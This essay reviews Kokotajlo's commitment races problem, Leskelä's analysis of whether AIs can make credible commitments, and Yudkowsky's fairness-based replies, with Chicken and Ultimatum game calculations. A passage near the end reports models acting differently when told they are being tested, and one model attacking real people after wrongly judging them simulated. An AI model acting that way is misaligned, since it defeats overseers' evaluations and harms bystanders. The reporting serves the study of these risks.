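# Anni Leskelä on credible commitment and Daniel Kokotajlo's commitment races problem

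## How a commitment race arises: Kokotajlo's 2019 argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, that powerful AI systems may rush to bind themselves to demands or threats before their rivals do, and may lock in disastrous conflicts by doing so. Much of his argument depends on whether AI systems could get one another to believe their commitments at all, which Anni Leskelä (2020) examined in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. According to *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, hired Kokotajlo in 2020 and listed Leskelä's post among its public research for that year. Leskelä thanks Kokotajlo for feedback but neither uses the phrase "commitment race" nor links to his post, so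 it is an inference that her argument bears on his. By the time of his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo had forecast AI progress for OpenAI, resigned, and become the leader of the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

### Commitment and the game of Chicken

An agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a future action or to a rule for acting. Committing can benefit the agent, even though it directly does nothing but remove options, because other agents adjust to what they expect the committed agent to do.

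The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose they have the following payoffs, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver dares | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view, the second driver can only swerve, for a payoff of −1, or crash, for −10. The second driver therefore swerves, and the first driver wins by having given up the option to swerve.

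Removing the steering wheel works when the other driver sees it happen. The choice is harder for a driver who must decide before finding out whether the other has already committed. Let q be the probability that the other driver has. Committing blind then leads to a crash with probability q, and otherwise the other driver sees the missing wheel and swerves, so the expected payoff is −10q + (1 − q), or 1 − 11q. A driver who waits and looks will swerve if the other has committed, and get −1. If the other has not committed, assume that both swerve and get 0. The expected payoff of waiting is therefore −q, so committing blind is better whenever q is below 10%.

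Now suppose each driver believes there is a 5% chance that the other has committed. Each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both throw out their wheels and get −10. Neither has allowed for the other reasoning the same way. Drivers who do allow for this do better. If each commits 10% of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They crash in one game out of a hundred on average, and each expects −0.1, compared with 0 if both waited.

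The worse the crash, the lower q must be for a blind commitment to be worthwhile. If a crash loses a driver 1,000 instead of 10, q must be below 0.1%, which might make agents with a great deal to lose hold back. But q is low early on, when the other driver has probably not committed yet, so a blind commitment looks attractive then. The longer a driver waits, the more likely it is that the other has already committed. This turns the game into a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns of the others' commitments, though all would do better if everyone waited.

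### Bullies and cowards

*The Commitment Races problem* concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Someone held at gunpoint who reasons this way compares losing a wallet with losing their life, and ignores the fact that the robber set up the choice. Kokotajlo's sense of the word is narrower than the one moral philosophers use, and he wants to exclude the looser usage in which anyone counts as a consequentialist because "obeying the moral law" is a consequence. He admits that the boundaries of his definition are fuzzy.

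Kokotajlo argues that such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, including those designed to exploit them. Their cowardice makes threats against them worthwhile, so other bullies make them. Concern for reputation normally limits this. For example, even a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over their lunch money if giving in once would invite a year of demands. But when the stakes are very high or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. If the agents are dividing a pie, the first to commit can get most of it.

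Kokotajlo adds that this can happen even in repeated games, and cites the folk theorem, a family of results on how threats of future punishment can sustain a very wide range of outcomes when players meet repeatedly. When a commenter asked how the theorem showed this, Kokotajlo replied that he had not meant it as a proof. He reasoned that if both players start by assuming that one of them will forever punish any departure from that player's favourite arrangement, that player gets the arrangement, and that an early credible commitment is a way to create this assumption. This is only a reasonable intuition about which of many equilibria the players will reach.

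Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which an agent learns about the others' commitments, its subjective timeline, rather than to clock time. At any point on that timeline, a consequentialist submits to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose that agent A works out on Monday, by studying how agent B reasons, that B will bind itself on Friday to demand nine tenths of a prize. If A is a consequentialist, it gives way on Monday, so B wins the race even though it doesn't commit until Friday.

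Knowing more can therefore be a handicap. An agent that knows nothing about its rivals can commit to a demand without being deterred by them, while a cowardly rival clever enough to foresee the demand has to give in to it. Kokotajlo made this point to a commenter who had suggested that the better-informed agent would win the race. Because learning about others is dangerous in such a race, an agent has a motive to commit before thinking.

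Kokotajlo's main example of committing before thinking is the decision to become updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its earlier beliefs, even after learning more. If it expected others to simulate it and yield to its demands, it will make demands and punish refusal, and keep doing so even if a real opponent does not yield. Becoming updateless thus amounts to making many commitments at once, one for every situation the policy covers. Kokotajlo thinks consequentialist agents have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as they can.

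Real agents are not logically omniscient. They need computing time to discover what follows from what they already know, so they must choose how long to study game theory and predict other agents before they freeze their policy. An agent that stops too early may bind itself to something foolish. One that continues too long may learn that another agent has already committed, and submitting will then be the best policy by its own standards. Kokotajlo explained in the comments that updatelessness does not prevent this, because an updateless agent still gives in to every demand that, according to its frozen beliefs, others have already made. He could not yet give a clear example of how this would end in disaster, but he said that he had once resolved to be updateless himself and was now glad that he had had no way to make the resolution binding.

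The pressure to commit is greater in acausal bargaining, which is bargaining between agents that cannot communicate but can predict or simulate each other. Kokotajlo credits the researchers Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with already describing the problem. In his own gloss, many other agents are watching your thoughts and acting on what they see. This makes bluffing impossible, and it also exposes hesitation, which seems to matter more. A driver loses nothing by privately planning to wait and see, but if the other driver can read that plan, he has a reason to throw out his steering wheel.

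### Two ideas of fairness

Unlike the agents described so far, the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example of a race that ends badly are not trying to exploit each other. After thinking briefly about game theory and commitment races, each modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

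Both solutions are rules for dividing a surplus, starting from what each side would get if the talks failed. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 alternative picks the efficient division that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both rules waste no gains, and neither depends on the players' names or the units used to measure utility. Nash held that removing options nobody would choose should not change the result, but Kalai and Smorodinsky held that the whole range of possibilities matters, and that a side whose possibilities improve should never get less.

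Kokotajlo gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is its share, x. B's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x), so B values the first portions more than later ones. The Nash solution maximises the product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), so x = 2/3 and A gets 66.7%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most utility it could have gained. That maximum is 1 for both, so x = √(1 − x), which gives A 61.8% and B 38.2%.

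Suppose A has bound itself to treat any share of a resource below 66.7% as an insult, and B has done the same at 38.2%. Their demands add up to 104.9% of the resource, and they go to war over the extra 4.9%. A would have had at least 61.8% under either rule, but a war that destroys the resource leaves A with nothing.

The example is awkward because both commitments were defensive. Each AI made itself impossible to bully, as a sensible adviser might have advised, and each used a respected standard of fairness. They would have avoided the war if both had committed to the same standard, whichever of the two it was. Agreeing that bullies should be resisted did not help, because that principle does not specify what counts as bullying.

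The Center on Long-Term Risk took the same view in a 2021 overview of its work on multi-agent systems. It listed incompatible commitments among the main reasons intelligent agents might fight, compared them to the outcome in Chicken where neither driver swerves, and cited commitment races as one way they could arise. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center still warns that credible commitments, though they might enable cooperation, could also let several AIs lock in demands that cannot all be met.

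Kokotajlo argued that the stakes justified much more thought than the problem had received, though he did not claim that this outcome was the default. If an AI with good values spent its existence fighting other value systems, he suggested, it could do so much damage that its makers would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal.

### Objections and replies

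One of the three objections Kokotajlo answers in the post is that no advanced AI would be so stupid, since even human readers can see the bad outcome coming and think of better commitments. He replies that an agent wants to learn more before it commits, but also wants to influence others who may be learning about it. The second wish pushes it to commit earlier, when it may be less wise than its critics. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or pocketing the larger part of it. Both gain if the passing continues, but each would like to stop it just before the other does.

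This reply seems right that an AI's intelligence when it meets other agents is no protection if it made a harmful commitment long before. But the reply assumes that the young AI is already a consequentialist in the narrow sense and can already bind itself permanently. An AI that lacked either property would have time to mature before committing itself.

Another objection is that threats, surrender to threats and costly fights are fairly rare in modern societies, so there is little reason to expect worse from AIs. The most important of Kokotajlo's several answers is that AIs could bind themselves in ways humans can't. A human can't simply decide to be bound for life. Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, kept a lifelong vow of revenge, but only after his father was murdered. An AI could alter its own code, for instance to install a "grim trigger", a strategy that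 cooperates until the other side defects once and then punishes forever. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to make the threat binding.

He also claims that credibility would be much easier for AIs than for people, especially in an acausal context. He gives this claim only one line, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Altering an agent's code may well bind it, but that does not by itself give others a reason to believe it is bound. A commitment that nobody believes wins no concessions, although it can still cause a crash. Acausal bargaining avoids this problem by assumption, since the parties can predict each other. For AIs that interact causally, somebody would have to inspect the altered code and understand it, and Leskelä examined whether that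 is possible.

His remaining answers are about deterrence. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. Reputation may also restrain them less, partly because their threats could be much more devastating, and partly because an AI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would prey on it if it showed weakness. He adds that the human record isn't very reassuring either, since people threaten and fight each other when there is no authority to stop them, and that we should want AIs to do better than we do.

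The third objection is that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would also accept many other silly arguments of the same form, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. He could have put this more strongly, because in the Chicken calculation above, committing early is the better bet for a driver who really does face a q of 5%. An agent therefore need not be generally gullible to accept the argument.

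### Forerunners, and how sure Kokotajlo was

Commenters pointed out that much of this was known before 2019. One found many of the core ideas in the second chapter of Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling gave game theory the term "strategic move" for a step by which a player restricts their own choices to change what others do. Such a move works only if the others can observe and believe it. Another commenter traced forum discussions of the problem back to 2009 and described them as mostly very confused. One idea in those discussions was that an agent whose reasoning resembles its opponents' cannot get ahead in the race to think as little as possible by deciding to use less computing power, because the opponents may well decide the same.

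The closest precedent is a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines people who never knowingly act against their own interests and who are transparent, meaning that everyone can see what they are disposed to do. In such a world, a person gains by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out threats, even when doing so harms them. Others will believe the threats and give way, and at the extreme a threat-fulfiller could enslave them. Parfit thought the answer was to become an equally visible "threat-ignorer", whom it is pointless to threaten.

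Parfit then tells a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and has enslaved the other by threatening to set it off. The slave becomes a threat-ignorer and goes free, which works only because the master had foolishly neglected to threaten to ignore such a change. The order in which the two make their commitments therefore already matters. Later the master forgets about the change and demands a coconut on pain of death. The slave ignores the threat, the master fulfils it, and both die. Parfit concluded that it had been rational to acquire the disposition but not to act on it over a coconut. The outcome is the same as a crash in Chicken, although each person had good reason to acquire the disposition that led to it. Kokotajlo mostly adds the setting, in which agents can rewrite themselves, can predict one another in detail, and may do both before they have thought very hard.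 Transparency plays the same role in Parfit's argument as the remark that credibility will be easy plays in Kokotajlo's, and Parfit acknowledged that he was assuming it.

Kokotajlo labelled the post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and concluded that he was not certain the problem was a big one. He thought it might be, especially if acausal trade turned out to be real, and said he would not be surprised if solving bargaining mattered even more than giving AIs the right values. He later added that the post had stood the test of time, and in September 2020 he called the problem "one of the most important things to be thinking about". The following February, he led an online session on how dire the problem was and how to solve it, announced by Raemon (2021) in *Meetup*. He told one commenter that over the past year his estimate of the problem's importance had only gone up, but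 he had made little intellectual progress on it.

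## Leskelä on whether AIs could make their commitments believable

Leskelä's post, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, is about whether AIs could make credible commitments to one another, meaning commitments that others have good reason to believe will be kept. It considers multipolar scenarios, futures with several powerful AI systems in which none dominates the rest and no outside authority is strong enough to hold them all to the law.

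Kokotajlo treats commitments mainly as a danger, but Leskelä's post starts from their benefits. Many theorists of international relations hold that states which would both prefer peace still end up fighting because neither can bind itself to keep an agreement. Even in peacetime, they spend heavily on weapons and on watching each other. AIs that were much better at committing could avoid such wars and spending. The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that commitments also make threats more workable, which could destroy a great deal of value whatever one's goals are.

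### Commitment ability

Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model or its real intentions. This is broader than the usual idea of binding oneself, such as by throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken, because it also includes giving others accurate beliefs about what the agent will probably do, or what it would do if they acted in a certain way. An honest agent that nobody trusts has little commitment ability. A successful bluff does not count as commitment ability, since it gives others a false model.

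Leskelä admits in a footnote that the definition has a loophole. An AI might sincerely promise not to attack but say nothing about a weapon it activated a year earlier and no longer controls. But requiring agents to disclose everything relevant would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter.

An approach to commitment has to meet three conditions to be useful in general. It should work for a wide range of promises and contracts, which Leskelä calls "general programmability". It should depend little on how the AIs are built, or at least suit the kinds of AI that people are likely to build. It should also be worth the resources it takes, given what else the agents could do with them. Leskelä thinks none of the approaches obviously meets all three conditions.

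### Transparent minds

Early writers on AI safety often pictured advanced AIs as elegant designs based on a deep understanding of intelligence. Two such AIs could believe each other's commitments after reading each other's source code, or having a trusted third party check it, because the code would reveal how each makes decisions. A program could also make its behaviour depend on the other program's text, for example by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. Game theorists study this as "program equilibrium". AIs with explicit utility functions might merge them, and would then have no separate goals to betray each other over.

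AI has not developed like this. Writing in 2020, Leskelä observed that progress came mostly from training in larger and more complex environments, and thought the resulting systems might be as messy and opaque as brains. They might even understand each other less well than people do, because people share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups, while AIs trained separately by different methods might have nothing similar to rely on. Leskelä credits this point to a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo.

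Superhuman AIs might later redesign themselves to be readable, if being trusted brought them enough trade. In that case, early AIs would be poor at making believable commitments, however capable they were otherwise, while their successors would be good at it. Readable AIs could still deceive others, though. Before rewriting itself, an AI could make changes in the outside world that serve its old plans, and checking for these would take a lot of resources.

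AIs that could not read each other's code might still learn to interpret each other from outside, much as human researchers now try to interpret neural networks. One proposal is to build agents out of small modules that others can check separately. Leskelä doubts that this would work, because an agent could use a trustworthy-looking module dishonestly and a module's behaviour may depend on its context. Designing agents to be readable may also make them less capable. Some interpretability researchers reply that so many different models can do any given prediction task that at least one of them is probably readable. This is less reassuring for general intelligence, where the AIs are competing and computing power is scarce. An inspector who can explain an agent's past decisions may still not know what it will do in a particular negotiation.

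### Verifiers and networks of trust

AIs that cannot understand each other might jointly build a central verifier that can understand them all. It would have vastly more computing power than any of its clients, and would judge whether each of them intended to keep its commitments. If all the clients took part in building it, none could easily rig it. It would not punish anyone, so agents with very different values might accept it, as long as they expected to gain from being able to make voluntary commitments.

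It is unclear how much more capable the verifier would have to be. Leskelä points out that researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly cannot explain how it works. One commenter on the LessWrong text objected that their failure to simulate the worm is hardly surprising, because they have its wiring but, as far as the commenter knew, not the strengths of its connections. An AI that received a complete copy of another AI would have both. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but being able to run a mind would not be enough to know its intentions. Leskelä expects that the verifier would have to rely partly on an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

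The verifier would also have to keep growing as its clients grew, and to use resources worth less than what they gained from their commitments. Leskelä suspects that those gains might eventually run out. But if that happened because the clients had already made most of the valuable agreements, they would have needed the verifier only during an unstable early period.

Another commenter asked whether such a verifier would be a singleton, a single agent that controls the whole world. Leskelä had set aside the idea of a central power that enforces agreements, because a world with one is not really multipolar. A verifier differs from such a power in that it only gives its opinion, but this difference depends on it having no goals of its own. Its clients would have to be confident of that even though the verifier is far more capable than they are. This is a harder version of the problem they built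 it to solve, and their main protection would be that they built it together.

Another approach takes fewer resources and uses whatever trust already exists. Suppose A and B trust each other because they share many modules, and B and C trust each other because of their history, but A and C have no such link. A and C can then verify their agreements through B. Cooperative game theory offers ways to reward B for this, such as the Myerson value, which divides the gains from cooperation according to who can communicate with whom. If A and C can make a deal worth 90, and only B can connect them, each of the three gets 30, even though B contributes only the connection. Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to realistic scenarios "shaky", since the links would depend mostly on which agents happened to exist. Human developers might be able to create more of these links on purpose.

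### Devices, delegates and reputations

Others can believe a commitment without understanding the agent that made it, if a simple mechanism carries it out. Leskelä's main example is a system, presumably built by the Soviet Union during the Cold War, that could launch a retaliatory nuclear strike based on sensor data with minimal human involvement. Such a system deters only those who know about it, and Leskelä notes that the Soviets hardly mentioned theirs to outsiders. Armies do something similar when they mobilise troops that would be impractical to recall, as do companies when they make investments they cannot reverse.

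These devices do badly on general programmability. A sensor can detect an explosion, but not whether a partner has honoured the spirit of a complicated trade agreement. Even a sincere owner may choose the wrong trigger. Unusual weather has helped cause false alarms that brought nuclear forces close to launching, and an AI might find it even harder to choose a trigger for rivals it understands poorly. A cunning owner may arrange the surroundings so that the device never goes off.

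An agent can also appoint a delegate whose incentives differ from its own. If a company's owners judge its manager only on whether the company stays in the market, a competitor thinking of entering must expect the manager to fight, even at a loss. But the competitor has to believe that the manager has those incentives, and an AI delegate may be just as opaque as the AI that appointed it. The AI could train a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watched, but enforcing the result would probably take a more general agent, which would raise the same problems of trust.

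Reputation gives agents a reason to keep their word when others can see their record and punish them later. Leskelä considers reputation unreliable for agents that plan far ahead. If stakes rise over time, an agent that intends to cheat later will still behave honestly while little is at stake. The highest stakes may also come last, when one side could wipe out the others and would then have no reputation to worry about.

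A commenter replied that this reasoning partly undermines itself. If honesty at low stakes is weak evidence of honesty at high stakes, fewer agents will be honest just to seem trustworthy, so the honesty that remains becomes stronger evidence, until the two effects balance. This seems right when honesty at low stakes requires some sacrifice. If it requires almost none, cheats have no reason to stop being honest about small things, and such honesty remains weak evidence. The commenter also pointed out that signals among very different minds could be quite arbitrary. AIs might even come to treat constant lying about small things as a sign of honesty about large ones. Finally, the commenter suggested that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a world in which many small interactions decide the important outcomes, which would make honesty worthwhile for longer.

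### Testing and inspecting neural networks

One comment proposed that two neural networks of roughly human intelligence could test each other by exchanging copies of themselves. Neither could look inside the other and find a plan to betray it, but each could place its copy of the other in imaginary situations, including ones where the copy would benefit from betrayal, and watch what it did.

The test fails if the copy can tell it apart from a real situation and acts differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that the most advanced models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown. This awareness doesn't by itself ruin the proposal, because an agent that suspected a test everywhere, even in real situations, would always have a reason to behave.

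There is some evidence that models act differently when told they are being tested. In a small experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

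Suspecting a test can also make an AI behave worse. During a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. An agent that reasoned like this might break a real promise because it had decided that the other party was simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so asking an agent about its own conduct is a poor substitute for testing it.

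Another commenter, more hopeful than Leskelä about inspecting AIs, thought that examining an advanced neural network might well be easier than hiding intentions in one. An agent could still change itself or hand over to a successor after the inspection, so the commenter suggested that it could bind itself, for instance through a blockchain, to use only the network that others had checked.

Inspection has improved since then. Anthropic's investigators now use interpretability tools to find signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. cheema reports that they linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is what a bargaining partner would most want to know. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues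 (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected. A developer can also study its own model with full access and no time limit, whereas a rival AI would probably see only what the other side chose to show.

### Why threats may be harder to prove than promises

Many of these methods need help from the party being convinced, such as reading the code, running the simulations or helping to pay for the verifier. A trading partner has a reason to help because it gains from a reliable deal, but the target of a threat may prefer not to listen. Leskelä therefore concludes that AIs should find it much easier to make cooperative commitments credible than to extort one another. Human institutions also favor cooperative commitments. In an example from a footnote in the post, a kidnapper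 could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if the ransom doesn't arrive.

Simple automatic devices are the exception. They represent complicated contracts poorly but suit destructive threats well, and the target can often see how they work with little effort.

The asymmetry also depends on agents verifying one commitment at a time. If an AI opens its whole mind to inspection to win trading partners, anyone who inspects it will also learn how it treats those who refuse its demands. A central verifier could decline to certify threats, and Leskelä suggests that its clients would want this rule because extortion makes them worse off on average. Nobody could impose such a rule on agents that read each other directly.

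*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay that links to Leskelä's post, argues that the asymmetry is reversed among human fanatics. People readily believe a fanatic who threatens to kill them, but not one who promises to help them, because they know the fanatic considers them evil. The essay's example of a worthless promise is Nazi Germany's non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, which Germany broke by invading two years later.

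The two claims are compatible because a fanatic's targets already know the fanatic's values and record, so they can believe the threat without verifying anything. Leskelä allows for this, noting that values can make commitments credible if they are common knowledge, and that human cultures have used religion in this way. An AI with a well-known hatred of some group might therefore find it easier to make credible threats than credible promises, even if it were as opaque as any other AI.

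### What this means for a commitment race

Leskelä does not apply these doubts to commitment races, but they weaken Kokotajlo's premise that credibility is easy to achieve. Even modest doubt changes the incentives a lot.

In the earlier Chicken game, winning is worth 1, a crash is worth −10, and both drivers get 0 if both swerve. Suppose the second driver has not committed and believes the first driver's commitment with probability p. If he believes it, he swerves. If he doesn't, assume that he drives on because he expects the first driver to swerve. Committing is then worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If A can reach C only through B, and each link is independently 95% reliable, p is about 90% and A should not commit. If a crash is worth −1,000, p must be above 99.9%. The threshold is lower if some disbelievers swerve out of caution.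 If half of them do and a crash is worth −10, it is 9/11, or about 82%.

Doubt also affects drivers who suspect that they are already in a race. With perfect credibility, a driver who saw a 5% chance that the other had committed expected 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting. If each driver recognises a real commitment only 95% of the time, and otherwise drives on, committing and waiting are both worth −0.0725, so committing first no longer has an advantage.

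This does not remove the danger, because an agent can bind itself without anyone believing it. Leskelä's last footnote grants that someone could privately commit to a threat whether or not the target listened, and calls this "at least" an unwise strategy. Commitments of this kind are also the ones that end in a crash. An agent that overestimates how transparent it is may think p is 99% when it is 50%. In Kokotajlo's story of two AIs with different ideas of fairness, the war can start even if neither believes the other's commitment, as long as each carries out its own.

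When commitments are less credible, agents that judge their own credibility accurately have less reason to join a commitment race, but the race is more destructive for agents that commit anyway. An agent whose threat is believed usually wins a concession without having to carry it out, but if the other side doesn't believe the threat, the two end up fighting.

If AIs become good at committing only later in their development, the commitment race may just be postponed. The delay would be useful if the AIs spent it learning about bargaining before they could make credible commitments. They would have less reason to wait to commit if they expected an early commitment to be verified and rewarded later.

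Leskelä's post does not discuss acausal bargaining, where Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit was greatest. The argument about uncooperative targets is much weaker there, because a target that chooses to predict others may discover a threat without being asked to verify it. But the doubts about opaque minds still apply. If an AI can't tell whether a rival is sincere even with a copy of that rival to study, it seems unlikely to accurately predict an agent it has never met.

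## Whether capable agents would refuse to race

Committing first is worthwhile only if others give in. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, argued that sensible agents wouldn't give in. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed.

### Making unfair demands unprofitable

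Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of a sum and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. If the responder always accepts such demands, everyone has a reason to demand $6 or more. Always refusing discourages these demands but leaves the responder with nothing whenever someone makes one anyway. Yudkowsky would accept the $6 demand with probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the proposer slightly less than $5 on average, so the proposer would have done better to ask for $5.

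The general rule is to accept with a probability slightly below the proposer's fair share divided by the demand. The timing of the demand makes no difference, so a proposer gains nothing by committing to it early. The drawback is that some deals fail. If the demand is $6, both players get nothing with a probability of about 1/6, and larger demands fail more often.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average | Responder's average if they always accept |
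|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $1 |

The responder recovers this loss only if the rule deters enough high demands. Suppose everyone would demand $6 from a responder who always accepts, but a fraction s of them ask for only $5 from one who follows the rule. Following the rule then earns 5s + 3.33(1 − s) on average, which is more than the $4 from always accepting if s is above 40%. If the demands are for $9 instead, s only has to be above 10%. The rule can therefore be worth following even if quite a few proposers ignore it, especially when their demands are very high.

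In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) applies the rule to other games, including Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −10 for a crash and 0 if both swerve), a driver who meets a committed opponent should swerve with a probability just under 10/11, so that committing earns the opponent slightly less than 0 on average. The same threshold applies when others sometimes disbelieve a driver's commitments, but here the other driver believes the commitment and sometimes drives on anyway.

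An earlier version of the idea appears in Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two agents play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One proposes an arrangement that gives it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky would refuse the 9, even though he might then get only 8, because accepting would reward greed. But he would accept 10 if the proposer got 11, because the proposer would still get less than the 12 it would have got from the fair split.

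Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, so his approach doesn't settle who is right about fairness, but it makes disagreements much less harmful. In Kokotajlo's example of two AIs, A demanded 66.7% of a resource when B thought A was entitled to 61.8%. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B would accept with a probability just under 93%, so they would fail to agree about 7% of the time instead of always going to war.

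The rule works best for final offers. If the responder turns down a $9 demand about half the time, and the proposer can then suggest an even split, the proposer averages about $7. Samin proposes rejecting all the early offers and randomising only over the last one. A commenter objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternative is worse than they expected, and that a responder may not be able to tell this from a tactic.

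### Why others might not back down

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about ideal agents. In his terms, an agent that follows this rule isn't a consequentialist, and he expects any agent worth calling rational to handle such cases safely. But he worries about the AIs that people will build. Experts asked for a theory of rationality would probably supply a standard one, which tells an agent to make the best of whatever others do. Developers might build such a theory into an AI, or the AI might pick it up from its surroundings while still immature. Narrow consequentialism also works well in many settings, so an AI might not outgrow it before entering a race. Another commenter knew of groups of people who had tried to follow theories of this kind but ended up punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles.

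Other critics doubt that the rule would be enough even for very capable agents. Yudkowsky developed his own decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents would have to betray each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and he recommended the same suspicion towards races in which whoever moves first gets $9. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from bargaining problems like these races. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to reach it, but in bargaining they want different outcomes, and becoming more capable doesn't change that.

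DiGiovanni argues that a commitment to fairness solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents make it, or if the others choose their policies in response to it. But the responder commits to the rule regardless of what the proposer has decided, to avoid exploitation. The proposer may have reasoned the same way and committed to demanding $6 regardless of the responder's rule. Insisting on $6 looks stupid once the responder refuses, but the commitment may have been a good bet when the proposer made it. Proposers like this don't back down, and nothing guarantees that those who do will make up the necessary 40%.

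Agents that share a decision theory could still differ in how they model a negotiation or whom they expect to meet. DiGiovanni nevertheless thinks that extreme demands will be uncommon, because more agents will accept fair demands, and that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

The 2013 proposal has a further weakness. Suppose a well-meaning AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy could agree in advance to accept a slightly wasteful compromise instead of fighting. Clippy may decline, because Friendly could demand more once it no longer had to fear a fight. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined. DiGiovanni suspects this is harder to verify than most commitments.

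Martín Soto, who has researched updatelessness with Abram Demski, pointed out that the other side can punish you in turn for your idea of fairness. A proposer who thinks $6 is fair could check what the responder considers fair and punish the responder if it isn't $6. A responder who wanted only the highest payoff would then adopt the proposer's standard. Each player must choose between trying to shape the other's incentives and adapting to the incentives the other tries to set. Soto thinks the choice depends on their early beliefs about each other, and he isn't convinced that all superintelligences will have similar enough beliefs to avoid a clash.

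Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would not compete to be one step more sophisticated than each other for a prize of $9. He expects agents above some minimum level of sophistication to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to try. If an opponent tried anyway, he would refuse any offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could do this but asked why most of them would. Not wanting to reward sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, and an AI that expects others to simulate it and give way has a reason to be stubborn instead. Soto's objection seems right, because Yudkowsky's policy gives an opponent a reason not to race only if the opponent discovers it before committing.

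Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, says that he and others have all got stuck at roughly the same point. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a decision theory, even an informal one. He finds it just as plausible that the solution is for everyone to race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either. He had been describing properties a solution should have, and could not derive a solution from first principles.

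### Refusing to look

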